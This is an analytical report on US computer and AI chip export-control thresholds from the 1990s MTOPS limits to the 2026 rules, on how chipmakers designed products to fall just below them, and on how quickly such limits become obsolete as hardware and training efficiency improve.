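
In 1996 US officials sorted countries into four tiers. From that year on, the table shows the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Its figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for Congress.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Multiple of the previous limit | Time until the next change |
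|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | None | About 2 years |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 | About 2 years |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 | 3 years 6 months |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 | 6 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 | 7 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 | 4 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 | 12 months |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 | 4 years 3 months |

Military buyers in tier 3 had a lower limit, 2,000 MTOPS from 1996, until officials merged the two in August 2000.

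GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, counted seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold rise in eight years. The yearly rate follows from the first and last limits:

(190,000 ÷ 195)^(1/8) = 2.36

The limit rose by 136 percent a year, doubling about every ten months. If the first limit is dated to 1992 instead, the rate falls to 99 percent a year. Nvidia's complete systems have recently improved about as fast as the old limit rose, but its single chips have improved much more slowly.

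The resemblance probably arises because the old limit also followed complete systems. In July 1999 officials set it just above the 12,251 MTOPS that Intel expected from a computer with eight of its upcoming Pentium processors. The 2002 limit matched a computer with 32 newer processors. Between those two limits, processors became about four times as fast, and officials based the limit on four times as many of them.

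The limits went a long time without an update before July 1999, so they came to cover too many computers. By October 1999, according to GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999), single processors from Motorola and AMD had reached 2,469 and 2,130 MTOPS. A computer with just one of these chips exceeded the limit for military buyers.

The US rules on how long licence reviews may take contained a separate threshold of 500 MTOPS, which dated from a 1993 decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in 2006 that it had repeatedly overlooked this threshold when raising the main limit, which by then was 380 times as high.

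### Clusters and the failure of MTOPS

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that work on one problem together. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, none of which needed a licence. The export limit at the time was 28,000 MTOPS. A committee that advised the Commerce Department had already reported the 70,000 figure in May 1999, when the limit was 7,000.

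Officials disagreed about how well clusters could substitute for single machines. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that people around the world could build a cluster but that running it was harder. Without a manufacturer's software, operators had to schedule hundreds of separate problems by hand. The Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that clusters did not match the best single machines. The State Department replied in 2002 that clusters could do the same work in the vast majority of applications, except for a few algorithms that were hard to split up.

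MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single computer's performance. It depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory or move it between parts. In December 1997 a group of officials, academics and industry experts found that real performance differed from the MTOPS figure by as much as a factor of two, and they expected larger errors soon. By 2000 government experts and computer companies agreed that the measure was outdated and invalid.

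A better formula could rank single machines more accurately, but people could still link machines that fell below the limit. The Commerce committee examined three alternatives to MTOPS, and none solved that problem. The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues sets its limit for whole clusters to avoid it.

### Five years to replace a formula

People had complained about MTOPS long before 2000. A 1995 Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments called it a poor basis for export control. In 2002 the State Department wrote that agencies and industry had been looking at alternatives for over 15 years.

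The US defence authorisation act for 1998 required the government to use MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) in regulating computer exports to tier 3 countries. Partly for that reason, the United States refused when the European Union proposed in December 2001 that Wassenaar members drop the MTOPS limit. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's MTOPS provisions.

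US officials also misjudged what other governments would accept. In 2002 the State Department thought Wassenaar members would reject a measure based on "adjusted Gflops", or billions of floating-point operations per second. It expected the measure to have the same problems as MTOPS and to favour some manufacturers. In December 2005 the members adopted a measure of this kind, adjusted peak performance (APP), which is expressed in weighted trillions of floating-point operations per second.

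The change took about two years once serious technical work began. The Defense and Energy Departments ran benchmark tests in 2004, the new limit went to Wassenaar members in April 2005, and the US rule took effect in April 2006. Congress never repealed the 1998 provisions. The president sent lawmakers the usual report on a new limit, which suggests the law had been less of an obstacle than officials had said.

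The first APP limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops. The formula weights vector supercomputers more heavily, so the limit allowed only 0.83 teraflops from one of them but 2.5 from a cluster of ordinary processors. In practice it was much looser than the old limit. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the United States had licensed 29 computers for tier 3 countries since raising the old limit in 2002, and that 28 of them would not need a licence under the new one.

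Wassenaar members agreed to raise the APP limit in 2009, 2011, 2013 and 2015. The 2013 agreement raised it from 3.0 to 8.0 weighted teraflops, because processors with four, eight or more cores had become normal, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014). The limit had grown by about 34 percent a year since 2005, a quarter of the MTOPS limit's growth rate. A single Nvidia B200 chip would exceed the 2013 limit for a whole computer.

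As of August 2026, US licence applications for computers still had to state APP, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade rules. But APP doesn't count most AI work, and the Bureau of Industry and Security put its limits for AI chips in separate entries.

### The 32-processor servers

The 2002 increase in the limit was premature. In a report to Congress dated 28 December 2001, the president predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available early in 2002. Such a server would come close to 190,000 MTOPS. The report named ten companies as makers of these servers.

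GAO contacted all ten companies. By May 2002, only Unisys was producing the server. The others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to, because the server lacked software and customers. A market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first quarter.

Defense officials said the prediction that these servers would flood the market came from industry representatives. A coalition of computer companies had asked for a higher limit in August 2001, and one of its two chairmen was the head of government affairs at Unisys. Commerce could have formally studied what foreign companies were selling, but its officials said the industry had made its case informally. Senior officials later added that they lacked the resources for such studies. GAO also found that Commerce had rejected a similar claim from makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, even though those companies had evidence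 of foreign sales.

Waiting a year would probably have done little harm. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, including six for China. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year. Commerce conceded that the market had grown more slowly than expected but argued that buyers could get the same computing power by clustering Itanium machines.

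The United States also acted alone. Other Wassenaar members still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS, so their companies needed licences for computers that American companies could sell freely. State Department officials worried that this would make later agreements harder. Commerce replied that the official US limit was also 28,000 and that the 190,000 figure applied only to an exemption, but GAO saw no practical difference. Officials later raised the limit on the control list itself to 190,000, according to a copy of the rule on vLex.

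### What the reporting rules cost in time

The 1998 act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, requires the president to justify each new level to Congress. The report must cover three subjects:

1. How far other countries can supply computers between the old level and the new one.
2. All the militarily significant uses of computers at the new level.
3. How those uses would affect US national security.

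The act applied to a second threshold, the notification level. Anyone who wanted to send a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 had to tell Commerce first, and five agencies then had ten days to object. If any of them objected, the seller needed a licence. The president could raise the ordinary limit for civilian buyers immediately, as in July 1999, but a new notification level could take effect only after six months, a delay that Congress cut to 60 days in October 2000.

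| Change | Announced or agreed | Report to Congress | New level in US rules | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification level of 6,500 MTOPS | July 1999 | July 1999 | January 2000 | 6 months |
| Notification level of 12,500 MTOPS | February 2000 | February 2000 | August 2000 | 6 months |
| Notification level of 28,000 MTOPS | August 2000 | August 2000 | February 2001 | 6 months |
| Limit of 190,000 MTOPS | January 2002 | December 2001 | March 2002 | 2 months |
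| Limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops | December 2005 | February 2006 | April 2006 | 4 months |
| APP rise of 2009 | December 2009 | February 2011 | April 2011 at the earliest | At least 16 months |
| APP rise of 2013 | December 2013 | July 2014 | August 2014 | 8 months |
| APP rise of 2015 | December 2015 | June 2016 | September 2016 | 9 months |

The dates for the last three rows come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, its 2014 rule and the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). The increase agreed in December 2011 was in US rules by July 2012, as the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) shows.

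After 2000, the compulsory wait was usually the smaller part of the delay. Officials took about seven months to report the 2013 agreement to Congress and 14 months to report the 2009 agreement. Wassenaar members also approve list changes only once a year, in December. If ordinary computers had passed the limit just after a meeting, correcting it at the 2013–14 pace would have taken about 20 months.

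The notification rule created a lot of paperwork but led to few licences. From November 1997 to August 1999 the government approved 4,092 computers for export to tier 3, and GAO found that only 141, or 3.4 percent, required a licence. The checks may still have been useful if they led sellers to avoid buyers who would have drawn an objection.

### The dispute over raising the limits

Computer companies argued that foreign competitors would take any sales they lost, and that exports paid for research that the US military relied on. The evidence for the first claim was weak. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) found only three global competitors, all Japanese, two of which had sold nothing to tier 3 countries. China, India and Russia could build machines of about 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS, but only in small numbers. The sales at stake were also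 modest. In fiscal year 2004, licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China were worth $35 million, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson.

Commerce had a better argument that did not depend on foreign makers. It called "foreign availability" a Cold War idea and said that what mattered was whether a buyer anywhere could get the computing power, including from American chips already on open sale. Clusters supported this view, making up 360 of the world's 500 fastest listed computers by November 2005.

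GAO mainly complained that nobody had worked out what the United States would lose by raising the limits. A 1998 study had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. When the president raised the limit to that level in August 2000, his report covered 22 of them. The study listed 47 applications that ran on computers between the old limit of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one. In April 2001 the Energy Department concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. The limit was already 85,000 MTOPS by then, and the president more than doubled it nine months later.

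After the 1996 rise in the limit, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. Those sales were already illegal, so a lower limit would not necessarily have stopped them. The case better supports GAO's criticism of another 1996 change, which made companies responsible for judging whether a buyer was civilian or military.

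The State Department thought GAO overestimated what the computers added, since weapons designers could do most of their work on uncontrolled machines, only more slowly. American engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer, which had about a quarter of the power of a mass-produced Pentium system by 2001. In 2006 the Defense Department said a full list of military uses was impractical because there were too many uses and computers changed too fast. GAO pointed out that the executive branch had never asked Congress to drop the requirement.

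GAO was right that the reports fell short of the law, and the executive branch was probably right about clusters. But neither side could name a speed at which computers became dangerous. The president's 1999 report concluded that computers below any given limit would still have significant military uses, and Defense officials said the market had determined the 2002 figure. Nuclear inspectors can start from the amount of material a bomb needs, but the officials who set the computer limits had no such quantity, so they based each limit on what companies were about to sell and had to move it whenever the products improved.

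## How long have US thresholds for AI chips lasted?

The US government has tightened its AI chip rules in response to new or redesigned products about every 10 months on average, or every 15 months counting only changes to the limits on processors. Other changes came from shifts in policy, and some of those loosened the rules again. Officials have kept the main threshold in the list, 4,800, for more than four years.

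The table gives the six main steps, counting from the day each took effect to early December 2026.

| Step | In effect | Parameters | What undid it | Months until revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | 21 October 2022 | Speed × bit length of 4,800 or more, and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more | A800 and H800 | 13 |
| October 2023 rule | 17 November 2023 | TPP of 4,800, or TPP of 1,600 with a performance density of 5.92; a lower tier beneath | H20 | 17 |
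| December 2024 rule | 2 December 2024 | HBM with more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre | Nothing so far | None in 24 |
| H20 licence demand | 9 April 2025 | Chips that match the H20's memory or link speed | Change of policy | 3 |
| January 2026 rule | 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second | Nothing so far | None in almost 11 |
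| November 2026 rule | 19 November 2026 | More than 12,000,000 TPP in total for certain data-centre customers | Too new to judge | None in under 1 |

### The A800 and H800

Officials based the first AI chip limits on an existing product, Nvidia's A100, much as they had based the 1999 computer limit on Intel's Pentium servers. The A100 had a performance score of 4,992 and links to other chips that carried 600 gigabytes per second. In its October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security set the limits at 4,800 and 600. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both.

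Nvidia therefore had to change only one property, and it chose the links.

| Chip | Speed × bit length | Links to other GPUs (gigabytes per second) | Licence under the 2022 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No |

The rule counted all of a chip's inputs and outputs except those to memory. The H800's total, including the connection to its host computer, is about 530 gigabytes per second, which is still under the limit.

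Nvidia confirmed the A800 on 7 November 2022, 17 days after the entry took effect, and the H800 the following March. The entry therefore matched Nvidia's product range for less than three weeks, and the US took about a year to revise it.

The transfer-rate test targeted the links between chips because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow links leave the chips waiting for one another. But engineers can hide much of the waiting by sending data while the chips calculate. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using communication software that its engineers had written for the H800's links.

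There is no official count of the A800s and H800s that reached China. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips for 2024. These figures cover only four companies and count orders rather than deliveries. The next rule stopped at least some of the 2024 orders.

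### Three chips under the 2023 limits

In October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer-rate test and kept 4,800 as a limit on TPP alone. It added the density test because buyers could otherwise replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security also created a lower tier, entry 3A090.b, for data-centre chips that a well-funded developer could still use to train large models. A chip falls into this tier if it has either of the following:

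- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

A seller could send these chips to China if it notified BIS and BIS did not object within 25 days. Nvidia designed three chips that did not require even this notification. The scores below are calculated from Nvidia's published speeds and the area of each die.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Nearest limit |
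|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

Each chip sits just beneath a different part of the rule. The H20 uses the same large die as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, with most of the arithmetic switched off:

2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The unused silicon still counts as area, so it helps the chip pass the density test. SemiAnalysis published the three designs on 9 November 2023, eight days before the rule took effect.

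Because the transfer-rate test was gone, Nvidia could also give the H20 the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second. The H20 has more memory than the original H100 (96 gigabytes against 80) and reads it about a fifth faster. It is poor for training but good for running language models, which SemiAnalysis expected it to do more than 20 percent faster than the H100, although its TPP is only 15 percent of the H100's.

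Far more H20s than A800s seem to have reached China. In mid-2024 SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s that year, at $12,000 to $13,000 each. A million would have brought in $12 billion to $13 billion, which is consistent with Nvidia's revenue from China of about $17 billion for all products in the year to January 2025. Nvidia reported another $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in April 2025, or 350,000 to 380,000 chips at the same prices. About 1.4 million is a reasonable estimate of the total before the licence requirement.

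By TPP, 1.4 million H20s amount to about 210,000 H100-equivalents. By memory bandwidth they match nearly 1.7 million H100s.

### Memory stacks and the H20 licence demand

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first put a limit on memory in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, explains that the new entry for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 3A090.c, applied from 2 December 2024, three days before the rule was published. It covers stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded that limit, and faster memory will exceed it by more, so the limit is unlikely to need raising soon.

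The US rule on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) arrived late. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected a ban. SemiAnalysis later estimated that about 13 million stacks had reached China from Samsung before the rule. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for about 1.6 million of them.

The entry also did not apply to memory that a manufacturer had already joined to a processor. Chinese companies could therefore still buy H20s, which contained the HBM stacks they could no longer buy separately. In January 2025 the leaders of the House of Representatives' committee on China asked the White House to consider controlling the H20.

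The US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's report to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. BIS imposed the requirement by letter to the company and left the thresholds in the control list unchanged. Such a letter takes effect at once, but other manufacturers don't learn from it what the limits are. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments.

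BIS could have controlled Nvidia's H20 chip in its December 2024 rule. It waited until April 2025 to require a license, which let through most or all of the 350,000 to 380,000 H20s that Nvidia sold in the last quarter before then.

### The January 2026 limits

The government then loosened its controls. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant H20 licences, and in December President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the H200 decision into the regulations in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such exports, but it now considers them case by case if the chip is below two limits.

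The rule names two chips that qualify, and both limits are just above the faster one.

| Chip | TPP | Share of the 21,000 limit | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Share of the 6,500 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | Over 99% | 6,000 | 92% |
| Nvidia B200 | 40,000 | 190% | 8,000 | 123% |

The MI325X's total processing performance (TPP) is calculated from AMD's published speed of 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Officials evidently set the threshold to separate two generations of products, not to mark a level of computing that would be dangerous. The highest TPP that can now qualify for review is almost nine times that of the H20, for which the same government required licences nine months earlier.

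The older limits still apply. A chip needs a licence once it reaches a TPP of 4,800, and BIS uses the new limits only to decide how to treat the application. The new limits cover only exports from the United States, so BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence to ship the same chip to China from a third country.

Drawing on its experience with earlier chips, BIS counts bandwidth to graphics memory as well as to HBM, so a manufacturer can't escape the limit by switching from HBM to graphics memory. The measure doesn't count SRAM inside the processor. A manufacturer's stated speed is no longer enough, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment.

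Two other conditions make it hard to design a chip to fit this rule. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. For each product, the total TPP a company sends to China must also be no more than half the total it has shipped to American customers. A model made only for China, as the A800, H800 and H20 were, has no American sales, so its limit would be zero. A half-sized B200 would meet both numerical limits but fail these conditions.

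### Renting chips in other countries

All the rules up to this point restricted where chips could go, so a Chinese company could still rent restricted chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example. One commenter warned of this after the 2022 rule. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it was also concerned and was considering a response, which came 37 months later.

The November 2026 rule covers such rentals once a data centre provides companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, a little more than one Rubin rack by dense speed. An exporter needs a licence only if it knows that its chips will go to such a data centre. According to Morrison Foerster, the total includes linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance work between them, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting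 a customer's chips between two connected buildings. The control covers processors and the computers that contain them, but not separate HBM.

Several other provisions extend the rule beyond new sales:

- A data centre that starts serving such customers after it has received the chips must get a licence then.
- Data centres that were already serving them above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.
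- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the exporter reports the shipment.

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. It will review licence applications for rented computing case by case.

As chips improve, a data centre needs fewer of them to reach this fixed limit, so the rule becomes stricter over time, at least until ordinary business customers start to exceed the limit.

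### Revisions that technology forced

Measuring how fast technology makes a threshold obsolete requires leaving out changes that officials made for other reasons. The clearest example is the AI Diffusion Rule, which was issued and later dropped for reasons unrelated to changes in chip performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the chip controls, added a control on the weights of advanced AI models, and would have created a worldwide licensing system that treated groups of countries differently. The Biden administration published it on 15 January 2025, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it.

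The withdrawal still left companies unsure whether some older requirements, which the Diffusion Rule had restated, were gone too. BIS answered one such question on 31 May 2026, a year after the announcement. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reported that a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company still needs a licence, as it has since November 2023.

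The other changes sort as follows.

| Change | Main cause | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 rule | Technology: the A800 and H800 | Tighter |
| December 2024 HBM entry | Technology: a missing component | Tighter |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Policy | Tighter, never enforced |
| H20 licence demand, April 2025 | Technology: a chip with little arithmetic and fast memory | Tighter |
| H20 licences, July 2025 | Policy | Looser |
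| January 2026 rule | Policy | Looser |
| November 2026 rule | Mostly policy: a known gap in scope | Tighter |

The last row is arguable. Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited rapid advances in cloud computing in their press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is now the government's official term for AI.) But companies had been renting out computing power for years, and BIS had issued opinions on it in 2009 and 2011. The timing looks political. According to the press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

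Three technology-driven revisions fall between 21 October 2022, when the first entry took effect, and 9 April 2025:

29.6 months ÷ 3 = 9.9 months

The HBM entry added a component and left the processor limits alone. Without it, two revisions remain:

29.6 months ÷ 2 = 14.8 months

The average interval is 12.2 months if all four revisions are counted, with the November 2026 rule as the last. Each average covers only two to four intervals, so one more revision could change it by several months. The averages also end at the latest revision, so they leave out the 20 months since April 2025, in which BIS has not had to change a limit because of a new chip. Dividing the whole period to December 2026 by three revisions would give an interval of about 16 months.

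The lack of new limits since April 2025 is weak evidence that the limits have become more durable, because Nvidia had much less reason to design another chip just under the 4,800 threshold once it could apply to sell the H200 in China.

Procedure accounts for very little of these intervals. The October 2022 chip entry took effect 14 days after BIS released the rule, and the 2023 rule took effect after 31 days. The January 2026 rule and the one in November applied on the day they were published. BIS can act this quickly because Congress exempted it from the usual duty to propose a rule and invite comments first. Nearly all of the 13 and 17 months was therefore spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do about it. An international body would need that time too, plus time for its members to agree.

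### Gaming cards and server processors

While the H20 stayed under the limits, the performance of ordinary products was rising towards them. BIS had foreseen this in 2023 and exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, so that the entry would not cover more of them as they improved. But the exemption applies only below a TPP of 4,800, which a gaming card had already exceeded.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, which went on sale in October 2022, has a TPP of 5,285. Under the first rule it needed no licence because its connections to other chips were slow. BIS later dropped the transfer-rate test, which brought the A800 and H800 onto the list, along with the RTX 4090, a gaming card. BIS softened the effect by letting sellers notify it instead of applying for a licence. Nvidia chose to sell a slower version in China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. It did the same with the next generation,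 reducing the TPP from 6,704 in the RTX 5090 to 4,750 in the version for China.

Central processors, which run the ordinary software on a computer, are a stranger case. CSET found that the AI chip controls were catching general-purpose processors of this kind. They qualify because manufacturers have added small matrix circuits to each core and keep adding cores. Intel's Xeon 6980P, a server processor from 2024, shows how close the arithmetic has become. It has 128 cores, and each can do 1,024 16-bit operations per clock cycle. At its base speed of 2 billion cycles per second:

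128 × 1,024 × 2 billion = 262 trillion operations per second

262 × 16 = a TPP of about 4,200

At 2.3 billion cycles per second, the TPP would be just over 4,800. Few companies would train a large AI model on such processors, since one H100 does more than three times as much matrix arithmetic and reads its memory several times as fast. But because Intel sells them for data centres, a processor that reaches 4,800 qualifies for neither the exemption nor the notification procedure, and the seller needs a full licence, as for an H100.

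The old computer limits had the same problem of over-coverage, which appeared here within about two years. BIS could fix it by raising the TPP limit, but the A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and would be among the first chips to leave the list. A test of memory bandwidth would better separate the A100 from the Xeon, because the A100 reads its memory at 2 terabytes per second, more than twice as fast as the Xeon.

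### Too much control, or too late?

Companies and trade groups have complained mostly that the controls are too broad and too rushed. In comments on the 2022 rule, some asked BIS to consult industry before publishing, and others wanted more time before a rule took effect. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that Chinese products would replace American ones. Huang made the same argument in May 2025, calling the controls a failure and saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent.

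The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that consultation helps and that longer notice reduces confusion. But it argued that delaying the 2022 rule by six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile the equipment and parts the rule was meant to withhold. The rush for Samsung's memory in 2024 supports this argument. The rush also weakens Huang's argument somewhat, because Huawei's leading chips, which took some of Nvidia's lost sales, depended on imported high-bandwidth memory.

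Critics on the other side argued that BIS kept regulating chips for training while demand for running models grew. The H20's record supports them. Its specifications were public in November 2023 and its memory speed was an obvious strength, but the government took 17 months to act. The delay mattered more as developers turned to models that reason at length before answering, because these models use much more of their computing to generate text.

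Both complaints have some truth, since the single limit on arithmetic was too low for a server processor and too high for the H20. The second error was much more serious. When a processor is wrongly listed, its seller has to apply for a licence or loses a sale, but the lack of a memory limit let through about 1.4 million chips that cannot be recalled. When BIS changed course in 2026, it allowed stronger chips than the H20 to qualify, which suggests that industry critics had by then persuaded it more than security critics had.

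## How long a delay between revisions would be dangerous?

If officials can accept a twofold error, an entry based on centrifuge output can go nearly six years without a correction. An entry based on the computing needed to train a dangerous AI model may need correcting after only four to eight months, because better training methods keep reducing that amount. Both figures come from the same formula, but the AI figure depends on how fast the required computing falls, which researchers have measured poorly.

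### The longest safe lag

Suppose a list is accurate on the day it takes effect, and the quantity behind its threshold then changes by a factor of r each year. After t years the threshold is wrong by a factor of r^t. If officials can accept an error of up to k, a corrected list has to be in force before r^t exceeds k. Taking logarithms gives the longest safe lag in years:

L = ln k ÷ ln r

With k = 2, a drift of 10 percent a year (r = 1.1) allows 7.3 years between revisions. A drift of 40 percent a year allows 2.1 years, and a threefold yearly change allows 7.6 months. The next table applies the formula to the measured rates for centrifuges and chips, and to two estimates of how fast AI training is becoming more efficient.

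| Quantity | Yearly change | Lag if k = 1.5 | Lag if k = 2 | Lag if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material needed for a bomb | Falls by at most 1.4% | 30 years | 51 years | 102 years |
| Centrifuge output | Rises 13% | 3.3 years | 5.7 years | 11 years |
| 16-bit speed of Nvidia's leading chip | Rises 53% | 11 months | 20 months | 3.3 years |
| 16-bit speed of Nvidia's complete systems | Rises 146% | 5 months | 9 months | 18 months |
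| Computing for a fixed AI capability, low estimate | Falls threefold | 4 months | 8 months | 15 months |
| Computing for a fixed AI capability, higher estimate | Falls tenfold | 2 months | 4 months | 7 months |

The first row spreads the threefold fall since 1945 evenly over 81 years.

Nobody can measure k directly, but existing practice suggests some values. The IAEA still assumes that a bomb takes 8 kilograms of plutonium, although one estimate is 2 to 4 kilograms, so nuclear inspectors may already be working with a figure that is too high by a factor of two to four. Chip limits leave much less room for error. The January 2026 limit on total processing performance (TPP) is less than 1 percent above the TPP of AMD's MI325X.

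For a treaty, k can be based on how long a secret project would need to train a model. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At half their peak 16-bit speed, those chips would take four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit for any training run. If the parties want a secret project to need at least a year to match what 10²⁴ operations can achieve today, k is four years divided by one, or 4. They then have 15 months to lower the chip limit if training efficiency triples each year, or seven months if it rises tenfold each year.

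A developer would finish in less than four years by waiting for better methods before starting. With threefold yearly progress, the fastest plan is to wait 16 months and train for 11, for a total of 27 months. With tenfold yearly progress, the fastest plan takes about 17 months. This assumes that researchers elsewhere keep publishing their improvements.

The lag includes the time officials take to notice a problem, agree on new wording and change national law. Under the amendment rule for Annex II, a decision takes effect after four months. If progress were tenfold a year, a list that can tolerate a twofold error would exceed that limit before the four months ended.

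### How fast training becomes more efficient

Researchers call this trend algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data. They usually measure it by comparing successive models that reach the same test scores with less computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the treaty limit they propose. If the computing needed fell to a third each year, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit after 15 months.

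Published estimates of the rate differ widely. An influential 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023 found that the computing needed for a given level of performance fell threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) used test scores that link many benchmarks together and estimated about sixfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviewed the evidence and gave tenfold as a best guess. The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to work on superintelligence. In its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, the first-named author of the draft agreement, found rates of 16-fold to 60-fold and expected about 20-fold for the following year. The lowest figure, 2.5-fold, comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the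 Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which pooled four estimates and gave most weight to the efficiency of running models.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing | Range | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 | 9 months |
| 2024 study | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 8 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 5 months |
| Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 4 months |
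| Scher's best guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 3 months |

The halving time is also the longest safe lag when k is 2. The last two ranges are 80 percent intervals and the 2024 study's is a 95 percent interval, so they are not directly comparable.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three lower estimates that agree closely, with halving times of six to eight months. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) produced one of them in *The Price of Progress* by tracking the falling price of running freely downloadable models and removing the effect of falling hardware prices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six. But Ho warned that all such work suffers from missing data, because companies rarely publish how much computing they used. Some trend lines are based on only a handful of models, and one implied an absurd 30,000-fold improvement in a year.

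Scher's figures are high partly because they measure catching up with a level that somebody has already reached. A developer can do this with little computing by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. According to Ho, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 3 percent of its training computing. Catching up also matters most for a control list, because once one company has built a dangerous model, officials need to know how soon a much smaller group could build its equal. The lower estimates may therefore be too reassuring, at least while stronger models are available to learn from.

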